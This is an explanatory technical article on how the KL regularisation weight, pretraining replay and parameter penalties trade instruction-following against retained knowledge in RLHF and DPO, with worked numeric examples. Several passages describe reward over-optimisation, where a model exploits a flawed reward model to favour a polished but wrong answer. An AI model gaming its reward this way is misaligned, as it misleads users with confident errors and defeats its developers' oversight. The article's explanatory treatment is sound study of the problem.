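# Instruction-Following and Retained Pretraining Knowledge in Alignment Finetuning: The Tradeoff and the Regularisation Weight That Sets It

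## What alignment finetuning changes and what can be lost

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This produces the base model. Developers then use alignment finetuning to make the model respond to requests in ways people find useful. Alignment finetuning covers instruction tuning, which uses examples of good responses, and preference training, which uses judgements of which response is better. It can also weaken some of the base model's abilities, such as translation or factual recall. Developers can limit this loss by keeping the finetuned model close to an earlier version of itself, but keeping it very close also limits the changes they want.

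### From predicting text to answering a question

Pretraining works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a document, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The probability the model assigns to a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …, and the loss that training minimises is the negative logarithm of that product. A token that the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6.

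Some tokens cannot be predicted from grammar alone because they depend on facts. For example, documents that contain the words "The capital of Australia is" mostly continue with "Canberra". Training a model to predict text well therefore stores the fact in its parameters, although nobody labelled it as a fact. The model may still not produce the fact on request. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of New Zealand? What is the capital of Fiji?", since a list of questions is a likely piece of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the same behaviour with France. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, makes the general point that predicting the next token on a web page is a different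 objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining loss and changes the data. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, wrap them in a template that marks who is speaking, and train the model to predict the response. They usually leave the user's words out of the loss, and they use a learning rate that Lambert puts at one to two orders of magnitude lower than in pretraining. The datasets are also small. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples. When asked for the capital of Australia, the tuned model responds, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." It can do this even if no tuning example mentioned Australia, because it learned the fact in pretraining and only the form of the answer from the examples.

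Preference training can mark a response as bad, or as acceptable but worse than another, which imitation cannot do. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare responses to the same prompt, such as "Canberra" and "Canberra, which was purpose-built as the capital." Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single score r. The standard assumption is that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Scores of 2 and 1 then imply a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring response, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore has no absolute meaning, and scores from different reward models are not on the same scale.

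Next, in reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just generated rather than from a fixed dataset. The score can be wrong because the reward model only approximates the judgement of the people who made the comparisons, and their judgement only approximates what users need. If hurried labelers had often picked a fluent, confident "Sydney", RLHF would push the model towards Sydney. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. They multiply this penalty by the KL weight, β.

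Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model or freshly generated responses. The loss compares each response's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the reference model, and training widens the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. Here too, β sets how strongly the reference model counts. Because only the gap enters the loss, DPO can succeed while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Any probability lost by "Canberra" and "Sydney" then goes to responses that no labeler compared. Lambert calls this preference displacement and regards its practical effect as poorly understood.

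### Why knowledge that finetuning never mentions can suffer

In a neural network, many of the same parameters contribute to both translating French and responding politely. An update computed from a batch of chat responses changes whatever reduces the loss on that batch, and that loss does not measure any damage to translation. During pretraining, such damage would tend to be corrected because the model would soon train on French text again. Finetuning data cover a small part of what the base model can do, so most abilities get no such correction unless developers arrange for it.

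Prompting is safer than finetuning in this respect because a prompt conditions the model for one conversation and leaves its parameters unchanged, whereas finetuning alters the distribution from which every later conversation starts. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the numbers 1 to 63. A model with these numbers in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. Finetuning on the same list shifts the model's probabilities for text in general towards text like the list, but does not make the model start new text with 64.

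*Catastrophic forgetting* is a severe loss of earlier abilities during new training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats the losses from RLHF as a case of it, but one where replaying old data is harder. Most research on forgetting trains a model on one task and then on another of similar size, so replaying a tenth of the old data takes little compute and covers the old task well. After pretraining, the "old task" is everything in the corpus. Lin and colleagues estimate that even a replay set four times the size of their RLHF data would cover only about 0.01% of it. Many developers who finetune a model also have no access to its pretraining data.

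Shared parameters can also help. Lin and colleagues suggest that a network's early layers hold features, such as good word representations, that are useful for both conversation and reading comprehension, so finetuning might improve both.

The 2023 paper *LIMA* gives a broader reason to expect little damage. It proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a finetuned model that does worse on a test has mostly changed how it responds. Lambert accepts something close to this for light finetuning but rejects it for recipes that use a lot of reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to reason at length and so raise its scores on hard problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used about 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of what its pretraining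 took, and Lambert reports that the compute used after pretraining has grown dramatically since Tülu 3. Training that is heavy enough to add abilities is presumably heavy enough to disturb some. It is therefore safest to use *forgetting* for a measured drop on something the model could do before, and to leave open whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach.

In work on finetuning, *alignment tax* now usually means lost performance on other tasks, but the term was originally broader. Wiktionary's entry traces it to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) describes the tax as the cost of insisting on a system that is aligned with human values. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax* page, this cost can include developers' time and extra computing power as well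 as lost ability. The page explains that the tax matters because nobody would have grounds to deploy an unaligned system if the tax were zero. Askell and colleagues applied the term to measurements on language models, running the same tests with and without a prompt that made the model behave as a helpful assistant. Ouyang and colleagues then used it for drops on public benchmarks during RLHF.

Even in the narrow sense, the tax depends on the baseline, so two studies can report different taxes just because their baselines differ. Ouyang and colleagues measured it relative to GPT-3, a base model. Lin and colleagues measured it relative to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so their tax leaves out any losses from instruction tuning.

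### What retained knowledge can mean, and how to test it

Facts are the simplest case. Evaluators ask questions that the model must answer from its parameters, and count the share it gets right. Many of these tests are multiple-choice, such as MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and ARC, which uses school science questions. Evaluators can score either the choice the model writes out or the option it gives the highest probability. Scoring the written choice also tests whether the model follows the answer format, which puts a base model at a disadvantage.

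Skills such as reading comprehension, translation and programming need other scores. The reading comprehension benchmarks SQuAD and DROP supply a passage and a question, and their score, F1, combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer that the model produced. For translation, evaluators use BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For programming, they run the code. Scores based on word overlap are sensitive to style. For example, if the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", one word in five matches (ignoring "the") and the model has produced the whole reference answer. F1 is then 0.33, compared with 1 for "Canberra" alone. The score falls by two thirds purely because finetuning taught the model to use full sentences, even though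 its knowledge is intact.

Finetuning can make a model less calibrated without changing its answers. Askell and colleagues describe a calibrated model as one that is correct 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To test calibration, evaluators group a model's answers by confidence, taken from either its token probabilities or its stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a base model gives "Canberra" a 70% probability as Australia's capital and a finetuned model gives it 99%, both are equally accurate on that question. But over a thousand questions of similar difficulty, the finetuned model may be badly overconfident, which accuracy scores would not show. Preference training could cause this if labelers favour answers that sound sure.

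Of what can be lost, variety of output is the least like knowledge in the everyday sense, but a base model does learn the range of things people write as well as the most likely one. Evaluators can measure variety by drawing many responses to the same prompt and comparing their wording or meaning. People don't want variety in the answer to a factual question, such as the capital of Australia, but they do want it in stories and ideas. Such requests are common. Among the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from customers, 45.6% were for generating text and 11.2% for brainstorming, compared with 12.4% for open questions.

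These four can change independently. A regularisation method that preserves MMLU accuracy may not preserve calibration, and a finding about translation is weak evidence about whether the model retains factual knowledge.

### How to test whether a model follows instructions

The most direct test is human preference. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on hired labelers, who judged responses to prompts from customers whose data had been kept out of training. The usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed opponent. Some researchers convert win rates into Elo ratings, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Such results reflect the preferences of the people who did the judging. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves,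 and not to human values in general.

Reward scores are easier to collect than human ratings, because a reward model can grade thousands of responses without people. But RLHF maximises this score, so a rising score can mean that the model has found flaws in the reward model. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality that people would see levels off and then falls. One safeguard is to split the preference data in two, train a reward model on each half, and use one for training and the other for testing. This check misses flaws common to both halves, such as a bias towards long answers.

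Instruction benchmarks lie in between. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a strong language model as the judge, and Arena collects votes from users who see two anonymous responses side by side. Style can influence the results of all three. Lambert notes that a few thousand training examples can raise these scores substantially without a matching gain in harder abilities.

### A dial with two ends

The KL weight is one of several settings that control how far finetuning can move a model from its reference model, and useful values lie between two extremes. If the weight is high enough, the penalty overwhelms everything else and the finetuned model stays identical to the reference model. A base model would then still respond to the question about Australia with more questions. An instruction-tuned model already answers "Canberra", so it would miss out only on polish. With no penalty, training pursues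 reward alone, and Lambert's examples of the possible output are repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters.

To compare settings, researchers plot each finished model by its alignment score and its retention score. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons and scores 70 on reading, model B wins 70% and scores 65, and model C wins 65% and scores 60. There is no reason to choose C, since B scores higher on both measures, but choosing between A and B means accepting a lower score on one measure. A and B lie on the tradeoff frontier (the Pareto front), the set of models for which neither score can improve without some loss in the other. Changing a setting does not necessarily move a model along the frontier, because a poor method can produce models like C at every setting. A better method shifts the frontier toward higher scores.

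The usual measure of how close one model is to another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from one model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under that model than under the other. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.8 and "Sydney" with 0.2, and the finetuned model answers them with 0.99 and 0.01. Averaging over the finetuned model's responses gives 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.8) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.2), or about 0.18. Averaging over the reference model's responses gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01), or about 0.43.

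The two values differ because they are averaged over different models' responses. "Sydney" almost never appears in the finetuned model's responses, but it makes up one in five of the reference model's. The RLHF penalty is normally averaged over the finetuned model's responses, so it is small when that model drops something the reference model would sometimes have said, and large when it often says something the reference model almost never would.

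KL divergence measures change, whether for better or worse, so it is above zero in this example even though the finetuned model has become more accurate. In RLHF, developers also compute it on the prompts used for finetuning, which may include no French translation or reading comprehension tasks.

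## What theory says the regularisation weight does

In RLHF, the KL weight β sets how much reward a model must gain to justify a given departure from the reference model. If training worked perfectly, a short formula would give the finished model from the reference model, the reward scores and β. This formula shows why the model changes smoothly as β changes, and why an intermediate β is best when the reward model is flawed. It also shows why β alone cannot guarantee that a model keeps its knowledge, so some developers also train on pretraining text or penalise changes to the parameters.

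### The objective and its solution

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and let π_ref(y | x) be the same probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward score of the model's own responses, and the second is the KL penalty averaged over the same responses.

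Lambert derives the solution in a few steps. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Next, define a new distribution, π*, by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms gives log π_ref + r/β = log π* + log Z. With this substitution, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Because Z does not depend on the model in training, the minimum occurs when that model matches π* exactly, which makes the KL divergence zero.

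When β is large, r/β is close to zero and every response keeps roughly its original probability. As β falls, differences in reward change the probabilities more. If one response scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 1.6 at β = 2, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Near β = 0, the highest-scoring response has nearly all the probability.

Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Since reward models differ in scale, β = 0.05 in one paper can impose a stronger constraint than β = 0.2 in another. Notation also varies, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses β for the inverse of the usual weight, so a larger β there means a weaker constraint.

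Because the formula multiplies reference probabilities, a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its score. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the same result. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that if every score lies between −B and B, the probability of any other response can rise or fall by at most a factor of e^(2B/β). For scores between −1 and 1, this limit is 2.7 at β = 2 and 55 at β = 0.5.

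Language models hardly ever give a response a probability of exactly zero, so the obstacle in practice is very low probability. If the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a trillion, that response must score 27.6β higher than one the reference model almost always produces to become equally likely. At β = 0.1, the difference is about 2.8 points. Even with a high enough score, on-policy training would be unlikely to find the response, because the model would almost never generate it.

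### A worked example with a flawed reward model

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference model has only three possible responses. It continues with another question with probability 0.70, answers "Canberra" with probability 0.25, and writes a polished paragraph naming Sydney with probability 0.05. The reward model scores these responses 0, 1 and 1.5, in that order, because it has learned to reward polished writing.

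At β = 0.5, the three reference probabilities become 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × e² = 1.85 and 0.05 × e³ = 1.00. They add up to 3.55, so the probability of "Canberra" is 1.85/3.55, or 0.52. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Setting | Another question | "Canberra" | Polished "Sydney" | Average score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0 |
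| β = 2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| β = 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.48 | 2.80 |

The average score rises throughout the table as β falls, but the share of correct answers peaks at about 0.52, near β = 0.45, and then falls sharply. Lowering β from 2 to 0.5 mainly moves probability away from responses that are not answers, which the reward model correctly scores lower. Lowering it further mainly moves probability from "Canberra" to "Sydney", which the reward model wrongly scores higher.

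The peak exists only because of the error in the reward model. If the reward model scored the Sydney paragraph 0, "Canberra" would rise above 0.999 at β = 0.1, and a lower β would always be better for this prompt. Developers can't calculate the peak for a real model because they don't know which scores are wrong, so they have to find a good β by experiment.

The choice of reference model matters as much as β. Suppose instruction tuning has already raised the probability of "Canberra" to 0.70 and cut that of further questions to 0.25. With this model as the reference, β = 0.5 gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 with a KL divergence of 0.22, compared with a probability of 0.52 and a KL divergence of 0.62 under the earlier reference. Phan and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy model with eight possible outputs. They kept the range of scores fixed and changed only which outputs scored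 highly. The KL divergence was small when these outputs were already likely under the reference model, and much larger when they were rare.

### Where β enters DPO

DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for two responses to the same prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, uses this to train directly on pairs of responses. Writing y₁ for the preferred response and y₂ for the rejected one, the loss is

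−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the same function that links scores to preferences in a reward model.

Suppose 73% of labelers prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. The loss is then lowest when the expression in square brackets equals 1/β. At that minimum, the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" are 7.4 times the reference model's odds if β = 0.5 and 22,000 times if β = 0.1, the same factors as in RLHF. A smaller β therefore moves the DPO model further from the reference model for the same preferences.

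DPO matches RLHF less closely in practice. If every labeler picks "Canberra", the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it at any β, and the length of training and the learning rate determine how far the model moves. DPO also never measures the KL divergence on newly sampled responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, since it acts only through the reference probabilities of the responses in the dataset. Both responses can therefore lose probability, which is called preference displacement. Lambert describes a remedy that adds the log-probability of the preferred response to the objective, with its own weight, so that training also keeps that response likely in absolute terms.

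### The most reward for a given KL

Developers can set a KL budget and maximise reward within it instead of choosing β. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the two problems are equivalent because each budget corresponds to some β. At the optimum, β is the rate at which reward rises with a small increase in KL. In the worked example, that rate falls from 2 to 0.1 between the first setting and the last.

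The budget can apply to the average over prompts or to each prompt separately, as in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). Separate budgets would need a different β for each prompt. Ordinary RLHF uses one β for all prompts, which allows more movement on the prompts where it increases the reward more.

Some developers have set the KL budget directly. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first researchers to apply RLHF to language models picked a target KL and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the KL was above the target and lowering it when below. Runs with different random seeds then ended with the same KL, which made them comparable. Most developers now use a small fixed β or none.

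Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the optimal model's gain in reward over its reference is exactly β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the worked example at β = 0.5, both divergences are about 0.62, so the gain is 0.5 × (0.62 + 0.62) = 0.62, which matches the rise in average score from 0.33 to 0.94. Earlier theory gave only an upper bound, proportional to the square root of the KL, and assumed that extreme scores are rare. The new result doesn't need that assumption, and it reproduces the square-root rule when scores follow a bell curve. In that case, doubling the gain in reward takes four times the KL.

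The result also lets developers estimate the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL before training, by scoring responses from the reference model. About a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model meant to respond safely to harmful prompts, then compared several methods with the limit. Best-of-N, which generates N responses and returns the highest-scoring one, came close to the limit, but it is impractical because it needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the high-KL end. DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, achieved substantially less reward at every KL tested. Changing β in real training therefore moves a model along a curve below the theoretical frontier.

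These limits concern the score from the reward model, which may be wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, for the optimal model, an error in a response's score contributes a factor of exp(error/β). The Sydney paragraph in the worked example should have scored 0 but scored 1.5, so its error factor is about 2 at β = 2, 20 at β = 0.5 and 3.3 million at β = 0.1. Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces independent errors, but not errors the models share, such as a tendency to overrate polished responses.

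This helps explain why some recent developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty to a reference model. Much of such models' training uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, and Lambert considers these much less prone to over-optimisation. But over-optimisation is only one reason for a penalty. Another is to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, such as translating French when the model is being trained on coding problems.

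The frontier also uses KL as its only measure of retention, and KL is an imperfect measure of retained knowledge. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that KL on the new task predicted forgetting well, but *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found only a moderate correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another.

### Why training may not reach the optimum

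The formula for π* describes the result of perfect training, but a real model has to reach it in small steps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this can take a very long time even from a good start. They study REINFORCE, the simple algorithm that PPO and GRPO build on, and construct a case with one prompt where the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response. During training, the average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best response can become exponentially small before it recovers.

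REINFORCE changes the probability of common responses fastest, so a common, fairly good response can take probability from a rarer and better one. Once the model almost never produces the best response, it gets almost no signal to learn from. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty has a strong effect only after the best response has lost most of its probability.

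Huang and colleagues show that developers can avoid the problem by repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. Each stage can then use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. However, these resets have a drawback for retention that the proof does not consider. After each one, the penalty no longer pulls the model towards the original, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. The proof of slow training also uses a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each response. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in real networks but do not prove it.

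### The two directions of KL

Researchers call the usual RLHF penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses instead. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the objectives that result from using each as the penalty, and their optimal models differ. With forward KL, as *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives, the optimum is

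π(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / (c − r(x, y)),

where c is a number above the highest score, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. A low score now divides a response's probability by a moderate number, whereas in the reverse-KL solution it shrinks the probability exponentially.

In the worked example at β = 0.1, the forward penalty leaves another question with a probability of 0.05, while the reverse penalty leaves it with about 4 in a million. Forward KL is therefore better at keeping responses that the reference model often gave, but it is worse at stopping the model from exploiting a rare response with an inflated score. At β = 0.5, the Sydney paragraph gets a probability of 0.54 under the forward penalty and 0.28 under the reverse one. Forward KL weights each response by its reference probability, so changing the probability of a response that started at 0.05 hardly affects the penalty,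 as long as the common responses keep enough probability.

Neither forward nor reverse KL guarantees varied responses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that even with forward KL, the responses other than the top-scoring one together keep at most β/Δ of the probability, where β is the regularisation weight and Δ is the gap in score between the best response and the next. When β is small compared with Δ, the model gives almost all its probability to one response. Variety is also not always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training a small model on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's output more varied than the task required.

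Lambert shows that minimising the instruction-tuning loss is the same as minimising the forward KL from the training examples to the model. This loss contains no reference model, so any pull towards the base model has to come from an added term. One such term is a reverse-KL penalty, but when *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tried it on Qwen3-8B, it gave no reliable tradeoff between learning and retention.

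### What the KL penalty leaves unprotected

If the finetuning prompts include no French translation, the RLHF objective doesn't depend on how well the model translates French. The formula for π* also covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't determine what happens to French. A strong penalty may still help, because French shares parameters with everything else and a model that changes less on English prompts will often change less on French ones, though no value of β guarantees this.

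In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) make the same point about eleven methods for reducing forgetting, which they group by what each one holds fixed. Methods that compare the model's outputs on the finetuning data limit how much those outputs change on translation prompts, but don't constrain its behaviour elsewhere. Methods that use a sample of other data can protect only the abilities the sample covers.

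Even on prompts that the penalty covers, KL does not measure how much a change matters. Suppose a finetuned model opens every response with "Certainly!", which the reference model did 1% of the time. This harmless habit adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the KL. Suppose also that accuracy on a question falls from 90% in the reference model to 50% in the finetuned one, and that both models always give the same wrong answer when they are wrong. This adds only about 0.5, a ninth as much as the greeting.

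Finally, the penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, so it also preserves any loss of knowledge in the reference. InstructGPT's reference was the instruction-tuned model. If instruction tuning had cut the probability of "Canberra" from 0.9 to 0.6, a larger β would have held it nearer 0.6. Using the base model as the reference avoids this problem, but the penalty then also pulls the model back towards continuing a question with more questions.

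### Adding pretraining text to the objective

Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the objective for InstructGPT, which is easiest to read in words and symbols together:

(average reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · E[log π(x)].

Here π_SFT is the instruction-tuned model, and x in the last term is text from the pretraining data. The last term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so maximising it trains the model to keep predicting ordinary documents well. The replay weight γ sets how much this term counts. Ouyang and colleagues call the model PPO when γ is zero and PPO-ptx when it is positive. The name InstructGPT usually refers to PPO-ptx.

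β limits how far the model moves from a reference model on customers' prompts, while γ rewards good predictions on a broad range of pretraining documents. French text in the pretraining sample, for example, directly trains the model to keep its French. Replaying pretraining data can also restore abilities that instruction tuning damaged. A KL penalty towards the instruction-tuned model cannot, because that model has the same damage. Consistent with this, Ouyang and colleagues found that a suitable γ reversed losses on two reading benchmarks that no tested β fully recovered.

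The reward and replay terms do not inherently conflict. A model with unlimited capacity could give its best response to every chat prompt and still predict every document as before, because these are different inputs. The terms conflict when the model runs short of capacity or when training finds a poor solution. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested the role of capacity by finetuning two small pretrained models on Spanish while penalising changes to their predictions on earlier text. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The other, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, had almost no spare capacity, so each gain in Spanish made its English worse, and the replay weight directly set the tradeoff between the two. According to Marek and colleagues, developers now use up to 60,000 tokens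 per parameter to train some models meant to be cheap to run, so small models in wide use may be closer to the second case. However, the experiment used models of about 6 million parameters and provides little evidence about where larger ones run out of capacity.

Replay does not always require the original data. Marek and colleagues had the model generate its own documents before finetuning. Because these documents are samples from the original model, training on them has, on average, the same effect as a forward-KL penalty towards that model. The researchers also tried measuring the KL directly by comparing the original and finetuned models' probabilities for every possible next token, which on average gives the same training signal with less random noise.

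The choice between training a model to predict replay text and training it to preserve its earlier predictions on that text matters most when the text comes from outside the model's original pretraining data. Marek and colleagues finetuned a small Llama model to write code in a hardware description language. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they used another developer's for replay. Training the model to predict this text increased forgetting, perhaps because the model also had to learn the new text. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. The term γ · E[log π(x)] is therefore safest when x resembles the model's original pretraining data, as it did for InstructGPT.

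### Penalties on changes to the parameters

Developers can also hold the parameters themselves near their old values. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2) · Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)² to the loss on the new task, where θᵢ is one parameter and λ is the strength of the penalty. It doesn't require old data or a second model's predictions.

Suppose the model has one parameter, θ, and the new-task loss is (a/2)(θ − θ_new)², where the curvature a measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum at θ_new. Setting the slope of the loss plus the penalty to zero gives a(θ − θ_new) + λ(θ − θ_old) = 0. The solution lies a fraction a/(a + λ) of the way from θ_old to θ_new. With no penalty, θ moves all the way to θ_new, and with λ = a it moves halfway.

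Now suppose the old-task loss is quadratic too, with its minimum at the starting point. After moving a fraction s of the way to the new minimum, the model has made 1 − (1 − s)² of the possible gain on the new task and suffered s² of the possible degradation on the old one. Going halfway therefore gives 75% of the gain with 25% of the degradation. Going 90% of the way gives 99% of the gain with 81% of the degradation, so the last few points of improvement do a lot of damage to the old task. This happens because a quadratic curve is flat near its minimum, so the first steps barely affect the old task and the last steps barely improve the new one.

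In a real model, some parameters matter much more to old abilities than others, but an L2 penalty treats them all the same. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), gives each parameter a penalty of its own. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes the loss as

(new-task loss) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

The factor Fᵢ, from the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's old predictions are to parameter i. The 2016 paper compares the penalty to a spring that anchors each parameter to its old value. EWC makes the spring stiffer for parameters that matter more to those predictions.

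Suppose two parameters both have a new-task curvature of 1 and the same distance to move, but their old-task curvatures are 10 and 0.1. With Fᵢ equal to the old-task curvatures and λ = 1, EWC moves the first parameter 9% of the way to its new-task optimum and the second 91%. This achieves 58% of the possible gain on the new task with under 2% of the possible loss on the old one. An L2 penalty that achieved the same gain would cause about 13% of the possible loss.

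EWC is also roughly a KL penalty on old data, calculated once before finetuning begins. For small changes, half of Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)² approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models on the data used to calculate F, ignoring interactions between parameters. This may explain why EWC did well when Scholz and colleagues finetuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for translation. Ordinary finetuning lowered the model's average on general benchmarks by 6.3 to 8.1 points, while EWC kept the drop to 2.5 or less. On an 8-billion-parameter model, however, EWC protected general abilities but not the ability to follow an instruction to translate formally.

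The neat tradeoff in the quadratic example depends on assumptions that finetuning can break:

- The old-task loss must be at its minimum when finetuning starts. Pretraining minimises the average loss over all its text, and developers usually stop it before it reaches even that minimum. The loss on a particular ability, such as translation, can therefore slope up or down at the starting point. If it slopes up in the direction of finetuning, even the first small steps have a noticeable cost. If it slopes down, finetuning improves the old ability at first, and there is no tradeoff to manage.
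- Both losses must stay close to quadratic along the whole path. This is reasonable for light finetuning, but after a large move the curvature measured at the start may no longer describe the loss.
- EWC assumes that each parameter's effect is separate. In a neural network, two changes that are harmless alone can do damage together, and a penalty that adds up the parameters one by one cannot detect this.

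Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, shows that with more than two tasks in sequence, the original method's penalties are not well justified and may count data from earlier tasks twice. Modern models often go through instruction tuning, preference training and then further reinforcement learning. A developer who adds a new EWC penalty at each stage may therefore protect the oldest abilities more strongly than intended, at the expense of new learning.

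## Experiments that vary the weight during training

Theory does not supply good values for β and γ, so researchers train models at several settings and test each one. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT and found that replaying pretraining text restored most of the abilities that reinforcement learning had weakened, while a stronger KL penalty did not. Later experiments mostly support a moderate penalty, but show that its timing and the choice of training data can matter as much as its weight.

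### The InstructGPT sweeps

Ouyang and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning started from a model trained on human-written responses for two epochs (passes through the data), with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The same model served as the reference. Each run lasted 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one response to one prompt. The default KL weight was β = 0.02, and runs with replay used a replay weight of γ = 27.8 and eight pretraining examples per episode. The two weights multiply quantities on different scales, so their values are not directly comparable.

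"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports a test of different values of γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more reversed the drop in performance on two reading comprehension benchmarks, SQuADv2 and DROP. As γ rose, the reward score on held-out prompts fell, but labelers' ratings hardly changed. A value of 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

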